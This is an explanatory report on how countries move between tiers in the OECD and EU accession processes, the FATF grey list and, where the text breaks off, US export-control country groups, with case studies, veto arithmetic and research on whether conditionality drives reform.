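The OECD and the European Union both publish what a candidate must do to join, but any existing member can refuse a candidate that has done it. A candidate needs both a technical finding that it meets the standards and the political consent of every member. Most of the broken promises arise because reform can earn the finding without winning the consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a developing country's deadline arrives regardless of what other governments think of that country.

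### Joining the OECD step by step

The OECD's Council, on which every member has a seat, must agree unanimously before membership talks can open. According to the foreign ministry of Bulgaria, which became a candidate in 2022, the Council considers whether there is political consensus and how ready the applicant is.

The Council then approves a roadmap listing the committees that will review the candidate and the standards they will apply. The candidate responds with an initial memorandum, which Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD* describes as a self-assessment against all of the organisation's legal instruments. Costa Rica had to state its position on 260 of them, according to The Tico Times (2015).

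The committees spend several years examining the candidate's laws and practices and asking for changes. Each committee then gives the Council a formal opinion. The candidate must also agree to respect the organisation's privileges and immunities. Finally, the Council decides whether to invite the candidate, and a Council text reaffirms that this decision must be unanimous. A country that accepts the invitation still has to ratify its accession at home.

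| Country | Talks opened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | May 2007 | Suspended March 2014, ended February 2022 |
| Colombia | May 2013 | Invited May 2018, joined April 2020 |
| Costa Rica | April 2015 | Invited May 2020, joined May 2021 |
| Brazil | January 2022 | Roadmap June 2022, initial memorandum September 2022 |
| Argentina | January 2022 | Initial memorandum November 2025 |
| Romania | January 2022 | 24 of 25 favourable opinions by April 2026 |
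| Indonesia | February 2024 | Initial memorandum June 2025, committee reviews under way |
| Thailand | June 2024 | Committee reviews began December 2025 |

Colombia took almost seven years from the opening of talks to membership, and Costa Rica took six. The OECD says the timing depends on how quickly a candidate supplies information and acts on recommendations. The progress of the three countries in the table that started in January 2022 supports this. Dumitrescu reports in *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD* that Romania had nearly finished its reviews by April 2026. Argentina had submitted its initial memorandum only five months earlier, according to the tax-news site RegFollower. Brazil submitted its memorandum in 2022, but President Lula, who took office the following January, pursued membership less eagerly than his predecessor.

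Indonesia's reported progress is harder to interpret, because the 80% figure probably measures how much of the accession process it has started more than how much it has passed. Indonesia is trying to become one of the quickest countries to join, according to Ghifari (2026), in *Indonesia nears OECD accession as progress reaches 80%*. The figure followed 25 committee discussions, and Indonesia is aiming for membership in 2028, according to Almira (2026), in *RI Akan Jadi Negara ASEAN Pertama di OECD, Proses Aksesi Capai 80%*. Those discussions are not formal opinions. At its first review, in April 2026, the environment committee found only about 60% of Indonesia's environmental policies in line with OECD instruments, Antara reported. In December, Indonesian officials were still preparing for a trade committee meeting in April 2027.

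Thailand is at a similar stage. Its finance vice-minister expects it to join the OECD within two years, according to EconoTimes' *Thai Finance Vice-Minister Sees OECD Membership Within Two Years* (2026).

### Consent at the OECD

RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, argues that the OECD keeps reviewing candidates until they are ready rather than refusing them membership. Russia is an exception. Its reviews had run for almost seven years when the Council suspended them in March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea. The Council ended the process on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Members had strong reasons for both decisions, but those reasons were unrelated to Russia's progress through the committees.

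Brazil met the political obstacle at the start of the process. It won American support with a concession at the WTO in March 2019, but still waited 34 months for accession talks to open because OECD members disagreed about how many candidates to accept and from which regions.

Indonesia may face a similar difficulty even if it satisfies every OECD committee. Israel is an OECD member, and Indonesia had no diplomatic relations with it when the talks opened. In April 2024 Israeli news outlets quoted a letter in which the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that Indonesia would have to establish relations with every member before the Council would admit it. Technical committees cannot judge whether that condition is reasonable. Indonesia denied that it was about to establish relations with Israel.

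### The EU's criteria, chapters and vetoes

EU leaders set the basic conditions for membership at Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and the capacity to apply EU law. They added that the EU's ability to absorb new members would matter too, which a candidate can do little about.

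Negotiators divide EU law into 33 chapters, such as taxation or food safety. They set benchmarks, specific tasks that the candidate country must complete before opening or closing a chapter. A country on the FATF's grey list works through an action plan in a similar way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses whether the candidate has met the benchmarks. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, then decides whether the candidate may take the next step.

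In 2020 the EU grouped the negotiating chapters into six clusters. Negotiators open the "fundamentals" cluster, which includes courts, corruption and democratic institutions, before the others and close it last. The 2020 method also made progress reversible. If a candidate stagnates or backslides, the EU can halt talks in some areas or suspend them entirely, reopen closed chapters, cut funding and withdraw other benefits. The Commission suggested that penalties could take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against them. Steps forward still needed unanimous approval, so the suggestion would have made it easier to demote a candidate than to promote one.

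A small risk of a veto at each stage of accession can become a large risk for the whole process. Opening six clusters, provisionally closing 33 chapters and admitting the country takes 40 decisions, not counting candidate status or the setting of benchmarks. If each decision had a 2% chance of being vetoed, the candidate would have a 0.98^40 chance, or about 45%, of getting through without a veto. Removing the veto from the six cluster openings would raise this to about 50%. Removing it from the chapter closings as well would raise it to 98%, because only the final decision could still be vetoed. This calculation assumes that vetoes are independent, but in practice a government with a grievance may block several steps in a row or save its objection for the end.

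### Montenegro and Ukraine

No country has joined the EU since Croatia in 2013. Montenegro is the closest to joining. It applied in 2008 and began talks in June 2012, according to the Council of the EU's *Montenegro* (2026). By 19 November 2026 it had provisionally closed 25 negotiation chapters, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The first 16 took 14 years, and the other nine closed under Ireland's presidency of the Council, which began in July.

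That acceleration is partly political, because EU leaders have become much keener on enlargement since Russia invaded Ukraine. It is also partly technical, because Montenegro could close few chapters until it met interim benchmarks on the rule of law, which it did in June 2024. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, said that the Commission's roadmap showed Montenegro had met all the closing benchmarks and could realistically close every chapter by the end of the year. Tageblatt's *Montenegros EU-Beitritt rückt in greifbare Nähe* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for entry. The EU can still reopen any chapter until the talks end, and every member must then ratify the accession treaty.

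Technical work on accession can continue without political consent, as it did for Ukraine. Hungary blocked Ukraine's accession talks for almost two years, according to OSW's *Ukraine and Moldova launch EU accession negotiations* (2026). Meanwhile, the Commission gave Ukraine and Moldova the benchmarks for closing all six clusters so that both could start changing their laws. Hungary withdrew its veto in June 2026 after Ukraine agreed to new rights for its Hungarian minority. Hungary had a new government by then, but its foreign minister still called the agreement a "fundamental condition" of Ukraine's integration, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, Ukraine officially resume accession negotiations* (2026).

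By 13 October Ukraine and Moldova had each opened 24 of their 33 EU accession chapters, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). Ukraine had hoped to go faster. But Poland and a growing number of other members preferred to open clusters of chapters gradually, according to a report relayed by European Pravda's *Hungary reportedly unblocks opening of sixth EU accession talks cluster with Ukraine* (2026).

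Ukraine would have had more reforms to complete even if Hungary had never objected. OSW found that Ukraine had completed about 15% of ten priority reforms for 2026, mostly concerning corruption and the rule of law. A government can blame a veto for delays that are partly its own fault.

OSW says that no member state opposes Moldova's membership, but Hungary's veto against Ukraine also blocked Moldova because the EU was handling the two applications together. Moldova lost almost two years over a dispute about the Hungarian minority in Ukraine, and no reform of its own could have ended the delay.

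### When conditions change what governments do

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier produced the best-known explanation of when an offer of membership leads to reform. In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), and in a book they edited the following year, they compared case studies of Central and East European candidates in policy areas including minority rights, public administration and environmental law. They asked whether governments adopted EU rules to get the reward, because they had come to believe in the rules, or because the rules solved a problem at home.

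The reward of membership explained most of the pattern. A government tended to adopt a rule when membership outweighed the domestic drawbacks of adopting it, including any power or votes its leaders might lose. It also had to believe that the EU would admit it if it complied and keep it out if it did not. Clear conditions and a reward that was not too distant helped as well.

The domestic burden of compliance mattered more for some subjects than for others. The EU's conditions on democracy and human rights worked only when its offer of membership was credible and the government could comply without endangering its hold on power. Vladimír Mečiar's government in Slovakia could not, and it did not change course even when the EU left the country out of the first group to begin talks. Voters replaced it in 1998, the new coalition reformed quickly, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with its neighbours.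 For ordinary EU law, the credibility of the offer mattered more. Once governments expected to join soon, they adopted even burdensome rules, and the burden mainly affected how long they took.

Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz later tested the argument statistically in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (2008). They followed 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. Offers of membership were strongly associated with democratic improvement, even after the researchers accounted for economic development and contact with the EU. Lesser offers, such as association or partnership, had much weaker and less consistent effects.

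These findings probably overstate what an offer of membership can do in less favourable conditions. The EU gave the prospect of membership to countries that looked likely to become stable democracies, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. In the 1990s, these countries also had large pro-European majorities and saw their neighbours advancing alongside them. Still, Slovakia's history is hard to explain without the incentive, since its exclusion became an issue in the election that removed Mečiar.

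The theory is close to the joining model set out earlier, but it adds the loss from reforming. Suppose a government would lose 30 by reforming and gain 100 from membership. It should reform if it thinks its chance of getting in afterwards is above 30%. If three other governments could each block it, and each has a 60% chance of consenting, the chance that all three consent is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The government therefore refuses to reform, although each of the three would probably have consented. An extra veto weakens the incentive to reform even if no one ever uses it.

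### North Macedonia's three vetoes

North Macedonia applied to join the EU in 2004 and became a candidate in 2005. In 2009 the Commission judged it ready and recommended opening talks. Greece withheld its consent because it has a region also called Macedonia and feared that the country's name implied a claim to Greek territory and history. The Commission repeated its recommendation in later years without result.

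In June 2018 the two governments signed the Prespa Agreement, under which the country would become North Macedonia. Domestic opponents boycotted the referendum on the deal, and turnout was only about 37%, though more than 90% of those who voted approved it. The government still won the two-thirds majority in parliament that it needed to change the constitution, and the new name took effect in February 2019.

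As agreed, Greece stopped blocking North Macedonia's entry to NATO, and the country became a member in March 2020. The name change therefore brought one large reward within 14 months.

The EU was different because other members had objections of their own. In October 2019 France led the opposition to opening talks, arguing that the EU had to reform its accession process first. North Macedonia could not meet this demand, since only the EU could reform that process. Its prime minister, Zoran Zaev, who had staked his position on the name change, called an early election. France's demand led to the EU's 2020 accession method.

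In March 2020 the members agreed in principle to start talks. Bulgaria then blocked the negotiating framework, which sets the terms of the talks, over disputes about history and about whether Macedonian is a separate language from Bulgarian. A French compromise ended the block, and the EU held its first accession conference with North Macedonia in July 2022, nearly 13 years after the Commission's first recommendation. Under the compromise, North Macedonia had to amend its constitution again, this time to mention its Bulgarian minority, before it could open any cluster.

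The government elected in 2024 refused to do this without assurances that no further demands would follow. Its voters disliked the concession, which gave it a reason to refuse, but its doubts were also reasonable. The country had already made one painful constitutional change to remove an obstacle, and had then met two more. Albania, whose application the EU had been handling alongside North Macedonia's, went ahead alone from 2024. In November 2026 the Commission proposed accession roadmaps for Albania, Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). Moldova and Ukraine had applied 18 years after North Macedonia.

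The EU has always required candidates to protect minorities and get on with their neighbours. Defenders of Bulgaria's position can cite this, and Hungary could do the same over Ukraine. But the two countries' demands differ from an ordinary benchmark in who decides whether the candidate has met them. The Commission assesses minority protection in every candidate against broadly similar standards. When a neighbour sets the condition, judges the result and holds the veto, the candidate has no independent finding to rely on. The 2022 compromise made Bulgaria's demand clearer by writing it into the official terms, but Bulgaria was still a party to the dispute.

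The outcome fits the theory fairly well. North Macedonia made a very large concession in 2018 by agreeing to change its name, when membership talks seemed likely to follow. It refused to make a smaller one after the promise had lost credibility. The comparison is imperfect because the government changed in 2024, and the party that refused had also opposed the name change.

### Fewer vetoes and earlier benefits

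IEP, a research institute in Berlin, argues in *A Europe that Acts* (2026) that unanimity has spread through the accession process by practice, making the process "increasingly disconnected from the reform performance of candidate countries". It recommends deciding the intermediate steps by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A single state could then no longer block a step.

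The Commission took up the idea on 6 October 2026 in its paper *Preparing for a Larger Union*, which recommends qualified majority voting for some interim decisions, including the opening of clusters, as Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026) reports. The final decision to admit a country would still require unanimity, and the paper mentions an "emergency brake" for essential national interests.

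This would have helped Moldova and probably North Macedonia, although Bulgaria could still have held back its objection until the end. A candidate might then be vetoed after fifteen years of work, which could be worse than an early refusal for a government that has lost votes over its reforms. On the other hand, a member may find it harder to reject a country that has visibly met every condition than to stop one that has barely started. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because the EU has never run its process this way.

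Another response is to give candidates some of the benefits of membership before they join. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Enlargement* describes "early and reversible access to slices of the Single Market", places in EU programmes, and payments that candidates receive only when they complete reforms. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, said in November 2026 that benefits "should not begin only on the day of accession", according to The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement gains momentum as ‘finish line’ in sight for Montenegro talks* (2026).

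Small rewards fit the theory because governments receive them soon after reforming. If Montenegro completes an energy reform and gets access to the EU energy market the next year, it has less need to trust a distant promise. But partial access can turn into a permanent halfway tier. Members that dislike enlargement may feel they have done enough, and a candidate that already has most of the economic benefits has less reason to make the last and hardest reforms to its courts. OSW describes German chancellor Friedrich Merz's proposal of "associate membership" for Ukraine as a compromise between governments that disagree about full membership, and a permanent halfway tier might begin with such a compromise.

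### Backsliding after entry

Sedelmeier found in *After Conditionality* (2008) that almost all of the new EU members complied with EU law better than almost all of the old ones in the first four years after the 2004 enlargement. This was unexpected because conditionality should weaken once the EU has granted membership. The new members had built strong administrations to get through accession, and these kept working after entry. Sedelmeier measured compliance using the Commission's records of legal proceedings against governments that had broken EU law. These records miss laws that exist on paper but aren't enforced, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

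Democratic standards have been less secure than compliance with ordinary EU law. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts and the independent media, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, downgraded the country to "partly free" in 2019. Poland's government took control of much of the judiciary after 2015. Both countries had met the Copenhagen criteria when they joined. They are the clearest cases among the thirteen countries that joined between 2004 and 2013, so backsliding is a real danger but not the usual result.

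The EU's strongest sanction is suspending a member's voting rights, but it can do this only after all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other, so the EU could do little with this sanction. Withholding money worked somewhat better because it did not require unanimity. In December 2022, a qualified majority of governments froze about €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary. Hungary changed some laws in response, but the large political change came when voters removed Orbán in 2026.

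The OECD has even fewer tools. Its founding convention lets a member withdraw but contains no procedure for expelling one.

Hungary also made later promotions harder. It used the vote it had gained as a member to stop Ukraine and Moldova from advancing. France, Germany and the Netherlands now worry that new members could "change governments and block policies" in the same way, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). If demotion is almost impossible, members have good reason to be slow to promote even a candidate that meets every criterion today.

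The Commission's October paper tries to deal with this by making the first years of membership conditional. Future accession treaties could include a 15-year safeguard clause, and in the most serious cases the EU could suspend a new member's votes in the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). The safeguard clauses in the 2004 accession treaty generally applied for three years, so they would have expired long before Orbán returned to power in 2010. A 15-year clause would have lasted until 2019.

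The clause would create an EU tier with a sunset term, and its members could lose their votes more easily than France or Hungary can. Candidates may resent that, particularly since an established member's conduct inspired the rule. The Commission is also trying to avoid making Montenegro the only country to face such terms, according to CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026). Still, 15 years of conditional membership could be much better for a candidate than waiting outside, if the safeguard persuades reluctant governments to let it in.

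## How does the Financial Action Task Force put countries on its grey list and take them off?

A country leaves the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by completing an agreed plan, passing an inspection and winning the consent of every member. Joining the OECD or the European Union also involves a technical test and a veto for each member, but countries often leave the grey list in two to four years. That record makes the procedure an obvious model to consider for access to compute.

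### A small club with two lists

The FATF sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 members include the United States, China, India and most of Western Europe. Nine regional bodies help it apply the standards in more than 200 jurisdictions.

The FATF began listing "non-cooperative" countries and territories in 2000. By 2006 only Myanmar was left on the list, according to *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a review by the law firm White & Case. The current system dates from 2010.

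Countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates. The black list is for countries that do not cooperate well enough with the FATF, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4. The FATF calls for enhanced due diligence on blacklisted countries, meaning closer checks on customers and payments. In the worst cases, it also calls for countermeasures, such as ending relationships with the country's banks. It does not call for either measure against grey-listed countries.

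### From a bad evaluation to a listing

Most cases start with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries assess a government's defences. They rate its compliance with 40 recommendations, which mostly concern laws and rules. They also rate how well the system works in practice on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. According to FATF's *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, any one of these results sends a country to the FATF's review group:

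- a rating of non-compliant or partially compliant on at least 20 recommendations
- one of those ratings on at least three of six central recommendations, which cover matters such as terrorist financing and customer checks
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

A single rating can decide whether a country is referred. A country that scores "substantial" on one outcome, "moderate" on eight and "low" on two meets the third test. If the experts raise one of the low scores to moderate, the country avoids referral, although it is hardly any better at catching launderers. The thresholds make referral more predictable, but they depend on expert judgements that a government can contest.

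These thresholds come from the evaluation round that led to all four listings in 2026. A new round began in 2024 under the procedures in FATF (2022), which the members have since amended.

A country can also enter the process without a poor evaluation if it stays out of its regional body, blocks timely publication of its evaluation results, or is nominated by an FATF member or regional body over a specific risk. Nomination has no numerical threshold, so it is the route most open to political influence.

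After a poor evaluation, a country has a year to improve before the FATF may list it. If it makes too little progress, one of four regional "joint groups" drafts an action plan in consultation with the government. The government must then make a high-level political commitment to complete the plan on time. The plenary, the meeting of all members, decides every listing by consensus, according to FATF (2025).

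Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq, and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the grey list in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports, which date from between June and December 2024.

A government on the grey list agrees to the plan that comes with its placement, which is unusual for a restricted tier. Its agreement is only partly voluntary, because a government that refuses to cooperate risks being put on the black list.

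### Richer countries first

For years the FATF gave priority for active review to countries with at least $5 billion in financial-sector assets, a cutoff low enough to include many poor countries. FATF (2024) announced new criteria for the next round. A country that meets the referral thresholds now gets priority if it is an FATF member, is classified as high-income by the World Bank, or has more than $10 billion in financial assets. High-income countries with two or fewer banks are exempt from the income test.

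The FATF will not prioritise the UN's least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk. Those that enter the process may get two years of observation instead of one. The FATF expected the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. It is too early to check, since the plenary adopted the first two reports of that round only in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

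This gives countries one more reason to stay on the UN list. Laos has left the list, so it will no longer have this protection at its next evaluation. It would get priority if its financial sector were above the $10 billion line.

### Monaco's 28 months

Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024, about 18 months after its regional body adopted a critical evaluation. A country on the list reports to its joint group, which meets three times a year. The FATF lets countries without an immediate deadline skip a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026.

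On 19 June 2026 the plenary made an "initial determination" that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. FATF (2026) lists six areas in which Monaco had made reforms, including making more requests to other countries to find and seize criminal assets, putting more resources into its financial intelligence unit, and seizing more property suspected of coming from crime. The published text gives no figure for how large any increase had to be, so the members had some discretion over when to call the plan complete.

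Monaco stayed on the grey list after the initial determination. Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, called the determination a preliminary pass because an on-site assessment was still to come. Inspectors on such a visit check that the country has begun to carry out its reforms, is sustaining them, and still has the political will to continue. In mid-October Monaco was still waiting for the decision (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*). The plenary removed it on 30 October, just over four months after the initial determination (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

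The inspection protects the FATF against reforms that exist only on paper, but it can also keep a country on the list after it has completed its plan. Syria and Yemen completed their plans in June 2014, and the FATF has not been able to visit either of them because of the security situation. Both remain on the list twelve years later, although the only missing step is the FATF's own visit.

### Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa

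| Country | Joined the list | Left the list | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | June 2018 | October 2022 | 52 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |
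| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 | February 2024 | 23 |
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 |

Pakistan's listing was the most disputed of these. The United States and its European allies nominated Pakistan in early 2018, before the country's next mutual evaluation was complete. China and Saudi Arabia reportedly objected at first and then relented. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan of seven items, based on the evaluation done since the listing. A month later India's foreign minister said his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan there, which Pakistan took as proof that the process was political.

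Pakistan had reason to complain, because it was given new conditions when it had nearly met the old ones, as North Macedonia was. But Pakistan's new conditions came from an expert evaluation rather than a neighbour's historical grievance, and it could meet them in 16 months. The original concerns also had substance. While on the list, Pakistan convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism.

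Critics objected more to the Emirates' removal from the grey list than to its listing. They doubted that a financial centre so popular with people evading sanctions on Russia could have fixed its problems in under two years. The list reproduced in KnowYourCountry's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024) no longer included the Emirates but still included Bulgaria, South Africa and Vietnam. The Emirates had the money to hire investigators and reorganise agencies quickly, which may explain much of its speed, but it was also an important partner for several FATF members. The public record does not show how much each factor mattered.

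South Africa's listing caused less argument. The FATF discussed the country's evaluation in June 2021 and put it on the grey list 20 months later, although South Africa was an FATF member. Years of corruption under President Jacob Zuma had weakened the country's prosecutors and tax authority, so few South Africans claimed that the findings were invented. South Africa completed the 22 items in its action plan and left the list in October 2025, along with three other African countries.

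### The October 2026 decisions

The grey list has shrunk from 25 countries to 18 since February 2025.

| Plenary | Added | Removed | Countries on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Laos, Nepal | Philippines | 25 |
| June 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands | Croatia, Mali, Tanzania | 24 |
| October 2025 | None | Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa | 20 |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
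| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October 2026 | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

The 18 countries are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

The plenary left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list. Iran had reported some progress in September, but the FATF found that its laws still did not properly criminalise terrorist financing, according to Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator. The FATF will consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratifies and implements two UN conventions in line with FATF standards, and will take Iran off the black list once it completes its whole plan.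 Myanmar faces enhanced due diligence but not countermeasures, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It could face countermeasures if it makes no progress by February 2027.

The FATF also decided to review how countries with significant cryptocurrency activity supervise it. The FATF will publish results in June and October 2027 but has not named the countries, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese report.

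Vietnam received the sharpest warning of any country on the grey list. The FATF listed it in June 2023, and the deadlines for all ten items in its plan expired in May 2025. In June 2026 the FATF urged Vietnam to act as soon as possible. Lecourrier.vn's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d’action contre le blanchiment d’argent* (2026) reports that the country's deputy prime minister signed a national action plan a week later. The October plenary was still not satisfied, and said it would consider next steps if Vietnam had made no tangible improvements by the next meeting, in February 2027. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, wrote that this put Vietnam "on notice".

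The FATF has not spelled out those steps, but it can move a country to the black list, as it did with Myanmar in October 2022, about a year after Myanmar's deadlines had passed. Cameroon, Haiti and South Sudan had also missed all their deadlines by June 2026, but the FATF only encouraged them to continue. South Sudan had made only limited progress, and Haiti's government was trying to carry out its plan during a security crisis. A missed deadline therefore gives members a reason to apply more pressure, but it has no automatic consequence. This flexibility spares countries that cannot do better, but it also makes the deadlines less credible for countries that can.

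### Does listing change what governments do?

By October 2024, the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions and publicly identified 112 of them. Of those 112, 85 (76%) had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, that repeats the FATF's figures. These figures do not show how many would have reformed without being listed.

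In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compares when listed and unlisted countries adopted FATF-compliant laws against financing terrorism. Few countries had adequate laws when the FATF began the current lists in February 2010, and listed countries adopted them sooner than unlisted ones. Morse argues that banks and investors did much of the enforcing, because they treated listing as a sign of risk and governments wanted to keep their access to capital.

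This is fairly good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering. Passing a law is much easier than convicting launderers, and nobody has a reliable count of the money they move.

Estimates of the economic penalty vary widely. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other inflows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These add up to 9.5%, not 7.6%, because the researchers estimated each separately, and none of the figures is precise.

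With an effect of this size, a country with inflows worth 10% of GDP would lose three-quarters of them. Some of the fall may have other causes, since a country whose banks and courts are getting worse is likely both to lose investors and to fail its evaluation. The estimate could also be too low, because investors can read a bad evaluation report more than a year before the listing, and any money that leaves in that time is not counted as an effect of the list.

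Earlier studies found less harm. Using records from the bank-messaging network SWIFT, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) that the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10% after it joined the grey list, while the number it sent did not change. In 2017 Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on cross-border bank flows. The studies measure different things over different periods, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Listing probably does some economic harm, but 7.6% of GDP is not a reliable forecast.

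Governments clearly fear the penalty for being on the grey list, and that fear may be enough to produce reform. The FATF relies on it, saying that its public warnings press governments to reform in order to "maintain their position in the global economy". Yet it officially tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers from grey-listed countries, although such cutoffs are what governments fear.

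### Objections to the procedure

The FATF's forty members decide whether to list countries that have no vote. The FATF has tried to involve non-members more by inviting some, such as Jamaica and Nigeria, to take part as individual countries, and in June 2026 it set up a consultative group that includes the heads of the regional bodies, according to FATF (2026). Neither change gives non-members a vote. A better defence of the system is that members face the same evaluations, and the FATF has grey-listed three of them: Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. Still, no member is on the list now. The new criteria prioritise members for review, so the next few years will show whether members apply those criteria to themselves.

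Any member can also use the consensus rule to protect its friends and hold back its rivals. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 and has not lifted the suspension, but it has never put Russia on either list. Published ratings and plans limit such favouritism in ordinary cases, because members would find it awkward to block a country that inspectors had just passed. These safeguards are weaker when a government is important enough for other members to accept the awkwardness.

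The evidence that countries reform only on paper is stronger than the removal figures suggest. All four countries added in 2026 had been on the grey list before and had left it during the previous decade. They returned partly because the FATF had made its test harder. Earlier plans mainly required new laws, while evaluators now also check whether the laws work. But the repeat listings also suggest that many governments had done what was needed to get off the list and then stopped.

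Countries can game the harder test too. Many action plans require more investigations and prosecutions for money laundering, and a police force can raise those numbers by pursuing small, easy cases. Some governments also use the rules as an excuse for repression. The FATF says it is especially concerned about Venezuela's supervision of non-profit organisations, and has asked the government to consider changing a 2024 law on them. The FATF's standards call for checks on non-profits only where the risk of terrorist financing justifies them.

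Poor countries have the strongest complaint, because they have fewer officials to carry out a ten-item plan and foreign banks can more easily stop doing business with their banks. The 2024 criteria reflect much of this argument, but they apply only to new cases. Angola, Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen, all among the least developed countries, must still complete their plans and pass the visit to leave the list, however little danger they pose to the international financial system.

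Leaving the grey list does not end every restriction either. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which overlaps heavily with the FATF's, and EU banks must apply enhanced due diligence to the countries on it. The European Commission tried to remove the United Arab Emirates after the FATF had done so, but the European Parliament rejected this in April 2024. The Emirates left the EU list in August 2025, almost 18 months after leaving the FATF's. The delay weakened the FATF's incentive, because completing its plan brought only part of the reward, although the Parliament was entitled to its own view of the risk. Monaco joined the EU list when the Emirates left, and the FATF's decision in October 2026 did not by itself take Monaco off.

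## How does a country change groups under US export controls?

A country changes groups under US export controls when the Commerce Department publishes a rule that moves it. The regulations give a foreign government no way to apply for a move and set no date for reviewing its placement. A country on the FATF's grey list has an agreed plan to complete, but a government seeking a better US group has to work out for itself what US officials want.

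### The groups and what they do

The Export Administration Regulations cover some military items and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. The country table is in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

| Group | Countries | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Most members of four multilateral regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Fewer licences, more exceptions |
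| A:5 and A:6 | Favoured partners | Broad (A:5) or narrow (A:6) use of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization |
| B | Most of the world | Several ordinary exceptions |
| D:1 to D:5 | Countries that raise national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile concerns, or are under a US arms embargo | Fewer exceptions, stricter review |
| E | State sponsors of terrorism and countries under a unilateral embargo | Tightest controls |

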